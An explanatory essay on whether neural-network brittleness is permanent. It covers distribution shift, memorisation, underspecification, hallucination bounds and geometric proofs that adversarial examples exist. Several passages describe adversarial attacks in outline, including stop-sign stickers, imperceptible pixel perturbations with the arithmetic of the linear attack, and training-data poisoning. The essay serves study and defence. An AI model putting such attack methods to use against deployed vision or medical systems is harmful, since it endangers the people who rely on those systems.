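# Is the brittleness of neural networks permanent, and how should safety engineers plan for it?

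## What brittleness is, and what "never fully resolved" can mean

A neural network is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data. Its designers arrange many simple arithmetic units in layers, and a training procedure sets the strength of the connections between them. These networks pick out pedestrians for driverless cars, look for tumours in medical scans and produce the replies of chatbots. They are often very accurate on average, but they also fail in ways that surprise their makers when inputs are rare, when conditions change, or when somebody alters an input to cause a mistake.

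Engineers usually call a system brittle when it functions well within some bounds and poorly outside them, the definition given in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020). The word also covers poor performance on particular inputs inside those bounds, since some of the strangest failures occur on inputs very similar to ones the network handles correctly. Some researchers believe that brittleness will never go away entirely, while others see a hard engineering problem that better methods will solve. The dispute matters to anyone deciding whether a network may steer a car or read an X-ray. Much of it arises because people use "never" for claims of very different strength.

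### How a network learns, and what its test score measures

The simplest case is a classifier, a network that takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. The photograph enters the network as a row of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The developers collect many photographs that people have labelled, run them through the network and compute a "loss", a number that grows with the network's mistakes. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that set the strengths of its connections, to lower the loss, and repeats this step many times. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even when it does, nothing guarantees zero loss on new images. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists this lack of a guarantee first among the difficulties of using networks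 where lives are at stake. Some theorems bound the loss on new inputs, but they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

Developers hold back some labelled examples as a test set. The network's clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered inputs that it gets right. Lohn notes that developers almost always draw the test set at random from the same pool of samples as the training data. If D is the distribution behind that pool, h is the classifier and y is the right label of an input x, the test estimates only the probability that h(x) ≠ y when x comes from D.

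This number is an average over D, so it doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. A classifier that scores 97 percent may spread its mistakes evenly across all kinds of object, or it may get one kind, making up 3 percent of the pictures, wrong every time and make no other mistakes. If the inputs in use come from a different distribution, the test score no longer estimates the accuracy users will see.

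### Three kinds of failure

Ordinary errors happen on familiar inputs, with no change in conditions and no attacker. According to the National Academies, the best computer-vision algorithm of 2025 was correct 97.0 percent of the time, so it still got about three in a hundred familiar images wrong.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Diagnostic networks trained on images from one make of MRI scanner lose accuracy on images from another. The National Academies describe a drone-racing system, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after a small change to the racetrack the human champions won easily. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out of action, and a number of Waymo's driverless cars froze in the street with their hazard lights on. The company halted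 operations for the day. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute, adds that the sudden wave of failures appears to have overwhelmed the remote staff who helped the cars. In Lohn's experiments, however, accuracy fell gradually as the inputs moved away from the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of people, so the word "brittle", which suggests a material that suddenly snaps, is partly misleading.

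In the remaining kind of failure, someone deliberately chooses an input that the model will get wrong. Researchers showed in 2018 that a few well-placed stickers on a stop sign made a vision model classify it as a speed limit sign. Others produced false diagnoses by altering medical scans in ways that radiologists could not see.

Ordinary error and shift can be hard to tell apart afterwards. In 2018 an autonomous Uber car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Its vision system had switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", and the car braked too late. We would need to know what was in the training data to tell whether this was an unlucky error on a familiar kind of scene or a kind of scene the data never covered. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. More data of the same sort reduces ordinary errors, but it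 helps much less with conditions that nobody thought to record or with attackers, who don't choose inputs at random.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues gave the attacker's inputs their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to an image could alter a network's answer at will. The modern definition starts from a perturbation set, the set of changes that the attacker can make. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, write it as U(x), the collection of all inputs that the attacker could put in place of x. An adversarial example for x is then

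an input x′ in U(x) for which h(x′) ≠ y.

A common choice of U(x) allows every pixel to change by at most some small amount ε. The robust error of a classifier is the probability, for a random x from D, that U(x) contains at least one adversarial example. If the attacker can change nothing, U(x) contains only x, and robust error equals ordinary error. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change they found. A better search may find more adversarial examples, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy on those inputs.

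In a well-known example, AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 made deep learning popular, correctly labels a photograph of a yellow school bus. Researchers then added a pattern so faint that the published illustration exaggerates it tenfold to make it visible, and AlexNet labelled the result an ostrich. The two photographs look identical to a person. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) remarks that this makes the phenomenon interesting, because a changed answer would be trivial if the picture had visibly changed too.

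In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show how many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Take a classifier that multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so with ε at 0.007 of the brightness scale, the total rises by more than a thousand times the average weight, although no single pixel has changed noticeably. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the changes mostly cancel out, so testing on noisy pictures does not reveal the weakness. They tried the attack on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from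 1.6 percent to 99 percent on images that people could still read. Deep networks are not linear in this way, but designers favour nearly linear units because they are easy to train, and the same attack worked on deep networks too.

The definition assumes that no change in U(x) alters the right answer. If U(x) lets an attacker redraw a 3 as a 7, the definition counts the correct answer "7" as a failure. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) avoids this by comparing the network's answer with the true label of the altered input, and it mentions a stricter version in which the true label must also stay the same. Under all of these definitions, robustness is relative to a perturbation set, so a network that resists all tiny changes to pixels may still fail on a stop sign with stickers.

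### Four claims of permanence

Bubeck and colleagues also drew up a list of four mutually exclusive reasons why every classifier known at the time was vulnerable. Turned towards the future, it becomes a list of things that "never" might mean:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but nobody can obtain enough data to learn it.
3. The data would be enough, but no feasible computation can find the classifier.
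4. No known method has found one.

The claim that no robust classifier exists is by far the strongest, because it covers brains as well as machines, and methods that nobody has invented. Human eyesight is evidence against it, at least for ordinary pictures, because people seem to classify them robustly with a low but nonzero error rate. The form of a neural network doesn't rule out robustness either. Goodfellow and colleagues cite a theorem that a network with enough units can represent any function to any accuracy, including functions that resist adversarial changes. The theorem leaves open whether training would ever find such a network, which is the question that the claims about data and computation address. Mathematicians have proved that no robust classifier exists for some artificial tasks, but it is unclear how far these proofs apply to real photographs. *Are adversarial examples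 inevitable?* (2018) calls its title question "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how the size of a change is measured.

The claim that no known method works describes only the record so far. It doesn't imply that brittleness is permanent, because a method could succeed next year even after a long run of failures. It is easy to move from this claim to one of the stronger ones without noticing, so when a writer says that "adversarial examples remain unsolved", it helps to check which claim they mean.

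*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes a case missing from the list, in which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run. The paper proves that this is true of some artificial tasks. It suggests that where a robust classifier for a natural task exists, an efficient way to learn it probably exists too and "we just haven't figured out the right algorithm yet".

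If the obstacle is a lack of data, it will help for engineers to spend time and money collecting more examples, but this won't help if the obstacle is computation. If no robust classifier exists for a given perturbation set, the remaining options are to keep the attacker from making those changes, add a different kind of sensor, or use something other than a classifier for the task.

### Never zero, and never low enough

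A classifier can count as robust in these claims and still make some errors. Bubeck and colleagues call a classifier robust if its error under the worst allowed change stays below some tolerance δ. The claim that no robust classifier exists is easy to believe when δ is zero, but it is much stronger when δ is one percent.

Aviation shows why the choice matters. Jet aircraft have never had a fatality rate of zero, and nobody expects them to. In 2022 the fatality risk in commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew once a day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, which is safe enough for almost everyone. Safety engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, meaning the level that society accepts for a given purpose. The National Academies state that "there is no perfect safety". A failure rate can therefore get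 low enough without ever reaching zero. To show that it will never get low enough, one needs a number for the failure rate, a number for the rate that the use can tolerate, and a reason why the failure rate will always be higher than the tolerable rate.

George Pappas, who chaired the committee behind the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, observes in the report that machine-learning researchers may be content with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while safety-critical systems need error rates of around one in a billion. His committee judged the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". That judgement applies to the network by itself, and a system that contains the network may do better.

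Attackers complicate the comparison with aircraft. A network that fails on one input in ten million may be acceptable if inputs arrive by chance, but if an attacker can find one of the bad inputs and present it at will, the average failure rate no longer describes the danger. Finding such an input may be difficult, though. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) distinguishes the existence of adversarial examples from the ability of an attacker with limited computing power to find them. A network could in principle have many adversarial examples and still be safe in practice if attackers can't find them.

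### The argument for permanence

Put together, the case that brittleness will always be with us has three premises and a conclusion.

- *Data.* A network learns from a finite sample of a world that is open and changing. It will meet inputs that the sample did not cover, and on some of them it will be wrong.
- *Adversaries.* Where somebody gains from a failure, that person will search for the inputs that cause it. The defender has to cover every input that the attacker can reach, and the attacker needs only one.
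- *Trust.* Nobody can read off from the parameters what a network has learned, and the training data may themselves be corrupt, so users cannot confirm that the faults are gone.
- *Conclusion.* Better methods can make brittleness rarer but cannot remove it, and anyone who builds on a network must plan for failures that remain.

The data premise explains why there are faults, and the adversary premise explains why rare faults become likely ones. The trust premise explains why no one can declare the problem solved, even if training has in fact removed every fault. Song, a speaker at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (2019), distinguished adversaries' attacks on a system in use from their attacks during training, in which they poison the data so that the system learns the wrong model.

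None of the premises holds everywhere. A network that sorts parts on a closed production line receives a narrow range of inputs, and outsiders may have no way to reach its camera. A certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the answer on a given input, addresses part of the worry about trust. The data and trust premises mostly show that good behaviour is not guaranteed, which is weaker than showing that bad behaviour is guaranteed. They support "never provably zero" well, but measurements are needed to show "never low enough".

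The worry that AI systems will fail in unforeseen conditions is older than deep learning. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman criticized a Pentagon plan for intelligent weapons, arguing that designers cannot anticipate all the circumstances a system will encounter. They spoke of a "fundamental limit" on its reliability. Carchidi, who quotes them, explains that the plan relied heavily on symbolic AI, programs whose rules people write by hand. Gary Marcus raised the same worry about deep learning in 2018, when he wrote that it was easy to make systems work in limited circumstances but "quite difficult to guarantee that they will work in alternative circumstances".

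Carchidi grants that machine learning may always be prone to error. He wants to change the technology, and proposes that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs. He has little faith in walling the network off from the rest of the system, because a component brings little benefit if its outputs no longer matter. The National Academies' committee has much the same doubts about networks, but concludes that engineers should design systems to allow for uncertain perception. He and the committee disagree mainly about whether engineers can build well around a network's failures.

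### People and ordinary software also fail

People misread signs and conventional software has bugs, so the useful comparison is how their failures differ from those of neural networks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites evidence that some of the images that fool networks also fool people who have only a moment to look. Lohn remarks that safety engineering has had a century to learn how to build reasonably reliable systems around fallible people.

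The designer of conventional software decides before testing how it will behave. For an automatic braking system, the programmer specifies the response to each speed and radar reading, and colleagues can check the code against that specification. A neural network determines its response during use, after testing is over, and there is no complete specification of something like "pedestrian" to check it against. Carchidi cites a 2024 test in which researchers at Arizona State University gave OpenAI's model o1-preview puzzles about stacking blocks. The model solved 97.8 percent of the standard set but only 23.63 percent of the puzzles that needed at least twenty steps, while a hand-written planning program solved them all. Newer models are much stronger. But the planning program is guaranteed to give correct answers within its narrow domain, while the model's high score on the standard puzzles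 gave no such assurance about the longer ones.

Human operators also vary more than copies of a network do, so a scene that confuses one driver will often not confuse the next. Copies of a network are identical, so every car in a fleet that runs them has the same faults. This does let engineers test the one design in far more depth than they could test every driver. Using different networks may not restore the variety, however, because *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reports that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with a different number of layers or different training examples.

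## Limits from data: rare cases, changed conditions and what tests leave undecided

The data premise is that training data are finite, many kinds of case are rare, and the data do not determine what a network does with the kinds they lack. These points are hard to dispute, but people disagree about how much they matter, which depends on how often a network encounters something new and how often it then makes a mistake.

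### How much a sample misses

Statisticians can estimate how often something new will turn up without knowing what it will be. Suppose a company records 100,000 street scenes at random and sorts them into types, such as "cyclist at a crossing" or "horse on a motorway", and 2,000 of the types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953, divides the number of types seen once by the size of the sample. The chance that the next scene belongs to a type missing from the recordings is therefore about 2,000 / 100,000, or 2 percent. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass.

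The estimate works because comparing the next scene with the collection is almost the same as removing one scene and comparing it with the rest. The removed scene's type is missing from the rest exactly when it appears once in the whole collection, which is true of 2,000 scenes. The chance that the next scene is of a new type is therefore about equal to the share of the collection that those 2,000 scenes make up.

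The estimate is accurate in absolute terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for a sample of size n. With 100,000 scenes, the typical error is at most a quarter of a percentage point. That is precise enough to tell 2 percent from 4 percent, but not to show that new types arrive less than once in a billion scenes. If no type appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, although the true chance of a new type probably isn't. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator of this chance, called the missing mass, has a small relative error for every distribution.

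More data reduces the missing mass, but slowly if there are many rare types. For example, if the frequency of a type falls with the square of its rank, cutting the missing mass by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as much data. The company would then need ten million scenes to get from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

The calculation assumes that the next scene comes from the same distribution as the recordings. If that distribution changes, for example after a move to another country, the old count no longer gives a useful estimate. A new type of scene also does not necessarily cause an error, because a network that has never encountered a horse on a motorway may still brake for it.

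### Memorising rare cases

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studied the pessimistic case in which a learner can't predict the label of a type until it has seen at least one example. He was trying to explain why networks fit nearly all their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones, when standard theory suggested that this would hurt accuracy on new inputs. In his definition, a network has memorised the label of an example if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong after training on everything else. The amount of memorisation is

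Pr[h(x) = y, trained with x] − Pr[h(x) = y, trained without x].

Suppose a training set of n pictures contains a single picture of some unusual kind. Memorising it helps if that kind makes up about one in n of all pictures, but not if the kind is so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. One example isn't enough to tell which is true. Where there are many rare kinds, those with a frequency near 1/n together make up a substantial share of all pictures, so a learner that ignores single examples loses accuracy. Since it can't tell which of them are worth memorising, it does best by memorising them all.

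Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training samples and 50,000 types, where each type's frequency is proportional to one over its rank. About 17 percent of the samples belong to types that appear once. A learner that doesn't fit these samples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner. But with ten equally common labels, even the best possible learner gets about 15 percent of new inputs wrong, because about 17 percent of new inputs belong to unseen types (by the Good-Turing estimate) and a guess among ten labels is wrong nine times out of ten.

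There is some evidence from real networks. Certain training methods protect privacy by limiting how much any one example can affect the result, which also prevents memorisation. Feldman cites work in which such a method reduced accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on handwritten digits, and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers. However, these methods add noise to training, which may also harm learning in ways unrelated to rare cases.

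The 15 percent floor depends on the assumption that unseen types are unpredictable. Real types resemble each other, so a house number in an unfamiliar typeface is still fairly easy to read. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks can combine memorised rare features, which would help with combinations they have never seen. Feldman's result is therefore better evidence about where errors will concentrate than about how many there will be. A network's performance on a rare kind of input may depend on a single training image, and methods that shrink a network or limit how closely it fits its training data can do the most damage on such inputs.

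### Equal test scores, different networks

The data may also fail to determine how a network will respond to altered versions of familiar inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data. The procedure returns one of these networks more or less arbitrarily, and the choice may matter a great deal once conditions change.

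Researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which fixes arbitrary details such as the starting values of the parameters. On ordinary test images, the networks averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

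D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medicine. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance differed more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one. A network is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The test used only 287 images from the new camera, but so much extra variation would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.007).

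Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of shortcuts. One network for diagnosing skin cancer took a shortcut by relying on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse. With underspecification, a network that behaves well under changed conditions may score as high as one that doesn't, so developers could choose the better one without losing accuracy. To identify it, they would have to test under the relevant changed condition, which an ordinary test set doesn't include.

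In the pixelation experiment, picking a better network from the 50 would not have helped much. The gap between ordinary and pixelated images was 56 points, more than twenty times the standard deviation between networks. Underspecification makes failures under shift hard to predict, but here it explains only a small part of how large they were.

### What more varied data changed

Some of the evidence against the pessimists comes from the same experiments. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger network that Google trained on about 300 million images and then adapted to ImageNet. They tested it on the corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings.

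| Test | ResNet-50, accuracy | BiT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 72.3% |

BiT was twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and five times as accurate on motion blur. It still lost about 34 points between ordinary images and ObjectNet, and its copies still differed from one another more under shift than on the ordinary test. But its gains over ResNet-50 show that the size of the loss under shift isn't a fixed property of neural networks.

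The cause of such gains is disputed. One explanation is that the training data already included inputs like the shifted ones. A collection of 300 million images probably includes blurred photographs and chairs lying on their sides, so a test that was a shift for ResNet-50 may not have been one for BiT. The other explanation is that variety leads a network to learn features that also work in conditions missing from its training data. Comparing the two networks can't show which explanation is right, partly because BiT is larger and was also trained on more data. Researchers would have to remove every image that resembles the test images from the large collection, retrain the network and measure how much of the gain remains.

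Collecting varied data is worthwhile under either explanation, but the two have different implications for conditions missing even from the larger collection. If BiT improved only because it had seen similar pictures, engineers will need examples of each new condition before they can rely on a network under that condition. Such examples can be difficult to collect in medicine, where the National Academies trace losses of accuracy to differences in patients, hospital procedures and equipment. Hospitals can avoid some privacy problems by training networks locally and sharing the networks instead of the patients' data.

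### Why language models state falsehoods

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The result is called a base model, and further training turns it into a chatbot. Both can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used the Good-Turing estimate to prove that a good base model will hallucinate at a certain rate, even if all its training text is true.

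Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. It also requires the model to be calibrated, so that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. In the simplest version, n documents contain at most one fact each, and unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. With probability at least 99 percent, the rate of hallucination is then at least

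(facts seen once / n) − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The leading term is the Good-Turing estimate of how often a new document would contain a fact missing from the training text. A calibrated model must assign about that much total probability to unseen statements. Because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. The last two terms are small when there are many documents and many possible false statements.

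Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears just once with a real answer, and let δ measure miscalibration. For birthdays, where each person has 364 possible wrong dates, the error rate is at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

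again with probability at least 99 percent, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, a fifth of them birthdays that appear once, a perfectly calibrated base model gets at least 18.9 percent wrong. It is reasonable to assume that δ is small for base models. If raising or lowering the probability of all the likelier statements together would reduce the training loss, training should already have done it.

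The theorem doesn't apply to every falsehood. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why a model must get arithmetic wrong, since it follows rules, or the titles of published articles, since they usually appear many times. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of documents, whether or not it is true. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship on models and found that the numbers varied a lot with the model and the data, so it drew only qualitative conclusions. The theorem is more useful for identifying which facts are at risk than for predicting a given model's error rate.

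### Answering "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program isn't calibrated, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. Developers can likewise train a chatbot to abstain, though it will lose some calibration.

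But a system that abstains on every question is useless, so *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how many questions a system can answer without ever stating a falsehood. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. Abstaining removed about two thirds of the errors and hardly any correct answers, but the newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

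Kalai and colleagues partly blame grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

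Models could get much better at refusing impossible requests. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. The models refused 31 percent of the time and produced code with no basis in reality 54 percent of the time. The best model produced such code 23 percent of the time, and the worst 90 percent. On requests that could be fulfilled, the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 attempts.

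### Easy questions in 2026

The strongest models now solve famous open problems in mathematics, but they still occasionally make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in total, on tasks such as counting mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. They gave each question to 18 models six times, without tools.

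The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is the chance of getting sixteen tries in a row right, four on each of the four variants in a question family. On that measure, they averaged 86 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, scored 97.8 percent on a single try and 92.4 percent on the stricter measure. If its mistakes had been spread randomly and evenly across all tries, it would have got all sixteen right only about 70 percent of the time, so its mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. The data premise would lead us to expect this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that gaps in the data were the cause. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused little trouble.

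Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and more reasoning helped little with them. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, a model gave the solution to a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

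These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People make mistakes too. Individual volunteers got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, and nobody tested whether they could do so sixteen times in a row. But people and models tend to fail on different things. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models, so what a person finds easy is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

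### A floor that depends on the data and the task

When inputs are drawn at random from a stable distribution, the overall error rate is at least M × q, where M is the missing mass and q is the error rate on unseen types. In the street example M is 2 percent, so a network that gets half of the unseen types wrong will fail on at least 1 percent of all scenes. A network that gets only one in a hundred of them wrong may fail on as few as one scene in 5,000.

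Engineers can reduce M by collecting more data or by restricting the system to conditions with few rare types. Better generalisation reduces q. Abstaining turns some errors into requests for help, if the system can recognise unfamiliar inputs and has a safe way to hand over. Where facts are arbitrary, q is close to one for any model that must answer, and only more data or access to a reference source will help. For photographs, none of these results sets a lower limit on q, and the improvement from ResNet-50 to BiT suggests that q can fall substantially.

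The data premise thus establishes a floor only for a given dataset and task, not for every future network. The floor also assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to cause failure. Resisting an attacker can require many more training examples than ordinary accuracy does.

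## Whether adversarial examples must exist for every classifier

The strongest claim of permanence is that no robust classifier exists. In 2018 several groups proved versions of this claim for particular kinds of data. Their proofs use only the geometry of the inputs and assume almost nothing about how the classifier works. But they do make assumptions about the data, and photographs seem to violate the most important one.

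### Concentration of measure

About half of all possible sequences of 10,000 coin tosses contain at most 5,000 heads. Nearly all the others contain fewer than 5,200, so changing at most 200 tosses, or 2 percent, brings them into the first group. Likewise, for any collection containing half of the sequences, more than 99.99 percent of all sequences differ from some member of the collection in at most 200 places.

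Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set of substantial size.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is made up of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, where each side runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Two random points in this cube are typically about 22.6 apart. But if a set fills half the cube, at least 99.3 percent of the cube lies within a distance of 1 from it. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label, so most points in a region are close to its edge.

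### The theorem and its proof

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about classifiers. They assume that each class of images has a probability distribution with finite density, that the classifier labels every point in the cube, and that the points it labels as class c fill at most half the cube. Let U be the highest density of class c, a single number unrelated to the perturbation set U(x). A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and U rises as the class is concentrated in a smaller region.

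Now pick a random picture from class c. With probability at least

1 − U × exp(−πr²) / (2πr),

the classifier either gets the picture wrong or gives a different label to some point within distance r of it.

The proof is short:

1. The points that the classifier does not label as c fill at least half the cube.
2. By concentration of measure, the points more than r away from that half have a volume of at most exp(−πr²) / (2πr).
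3. Only these distant points are safe, because an attacker can move any other point into the region with a different label.
4. Since the density of class c is never higher than U, the share of its pictures that are safe is at most U times the volume of the safe region.

The second step uses an older result about the normal distribution. Among all sets with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) gains the least probability when it expands by a fixed distance. Shafahi and colleagues extend this result to the cube with a function that turns normally distributed points into uniformly distributed ones.

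For a 32 by 32 colour picture with U = 1 and r = 1, the formula gives 99.3 percent. An attacker who spreads a total distance of 1 evenly over the picture's 3,072 numbers changes each by about 0.018, or 4.6 grey levels out of 255. So for data like this, almost every picture has an adversarial example that looks much the same, whatever the classifier.

### How quickly the guarantee disappears

At r = 1 the formula gives a probability below zero once U exceeds about 145, so the theorem no longer implies anything. In thousands of dimensions, even a slight restriction on the data can push U past that limit. Suppose a class fills the cube evenly except that no number exceeds 0.998. Excluding the brightest 0.2 percent of the range at each pixel shrinks the volume to 0.998 to the power 3,072, which raises U to about 470.

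The example with U = 1 is also unrealistic because if every class filled the whole cube evenly, the classes would look the same and no classifier could tell them apart. Ten classes that don't overlap must share the cube, so at least one of them has a U of 10 or more. With a thousand such classes, as in ImageNet, at least one has a U of 1,000 or more, and the guarantee at r = 1 fails for that class, whatever photographs look like.

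Allowing the attacker larger changes strengthens the guarantee only a little. At r = 10 (an average change of 46 grey levels), the guarantee still fails for a class that uses only 90 percent of the brightness range at each pixel. It is also weak when the attacker may change every pixel by at most a small fixed amount, the most common limit in experiments.

Shafahi and colleagues discuss several of these exceptions. Real images may lie on thin surfaces within the cube, where the density is infinite. A classifier that can answer "I don't know" need not label the whole cube, although an attacker could still push pictures into the "don't know" region. They also show that a large number of dimensions doesn't by itself make a task vulnerable. Enlarging pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels doesn't change the best possible robustness per pixel. In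 their experiments, small colour photographs were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with almost the same number of dimensions (3,072 against 3,136). They attribute this to the photographs' greater variety, which makes them fill more of the cube than digits do.

### What counts as an adversarial example

In this theorem, an attack succeeds if the classifier's label for the altered picture differs from the true label of the original, even if the alteration changed the correct label. Other theorems from 2018 define success differently, and whether a perfect classifier can be vulnerable depends on the definition.

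Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, count an altered input as adversarial only if the classifier's answer is wrong for that altered input. Under this definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. But they prove that in any space with concentration of measure, a classifier that makes even a few mistakes has a mistake close to nearly every input. This is because expanding the set of misclassified inputs a little makes it fill half the space, and expanding it a little more makes it fill almost all of it. For a classifier with an error rate of 1 percent and data spread evenly over the 3,072-dimensional cube, at least half of all images lie within 0.93 of a mistake and at least 99 percent lie within 1.86, which is an average change of about 8.5 grey levels. They left open whether the space of real images has concentration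 of measure.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses the same definition and shows the effect in a trained network. The network had to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it classified 20 million new points without a mistake. An attack that moved each point only along its own sphere, so that the right answer never changed, still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

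"Adversarial Spheres" proves that the average distance to the nearest mistake depends on the error rate. In 500 dimensions, a classifier that misclassifies 1 percent of the inner sphere has a mistake within about 0.10 of a typical point. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. However, the geometry allows an error rate of zero. With enough data, a simpler network whose form suited the spheres learned to separate them perfectly, so it had no adversarial examples.

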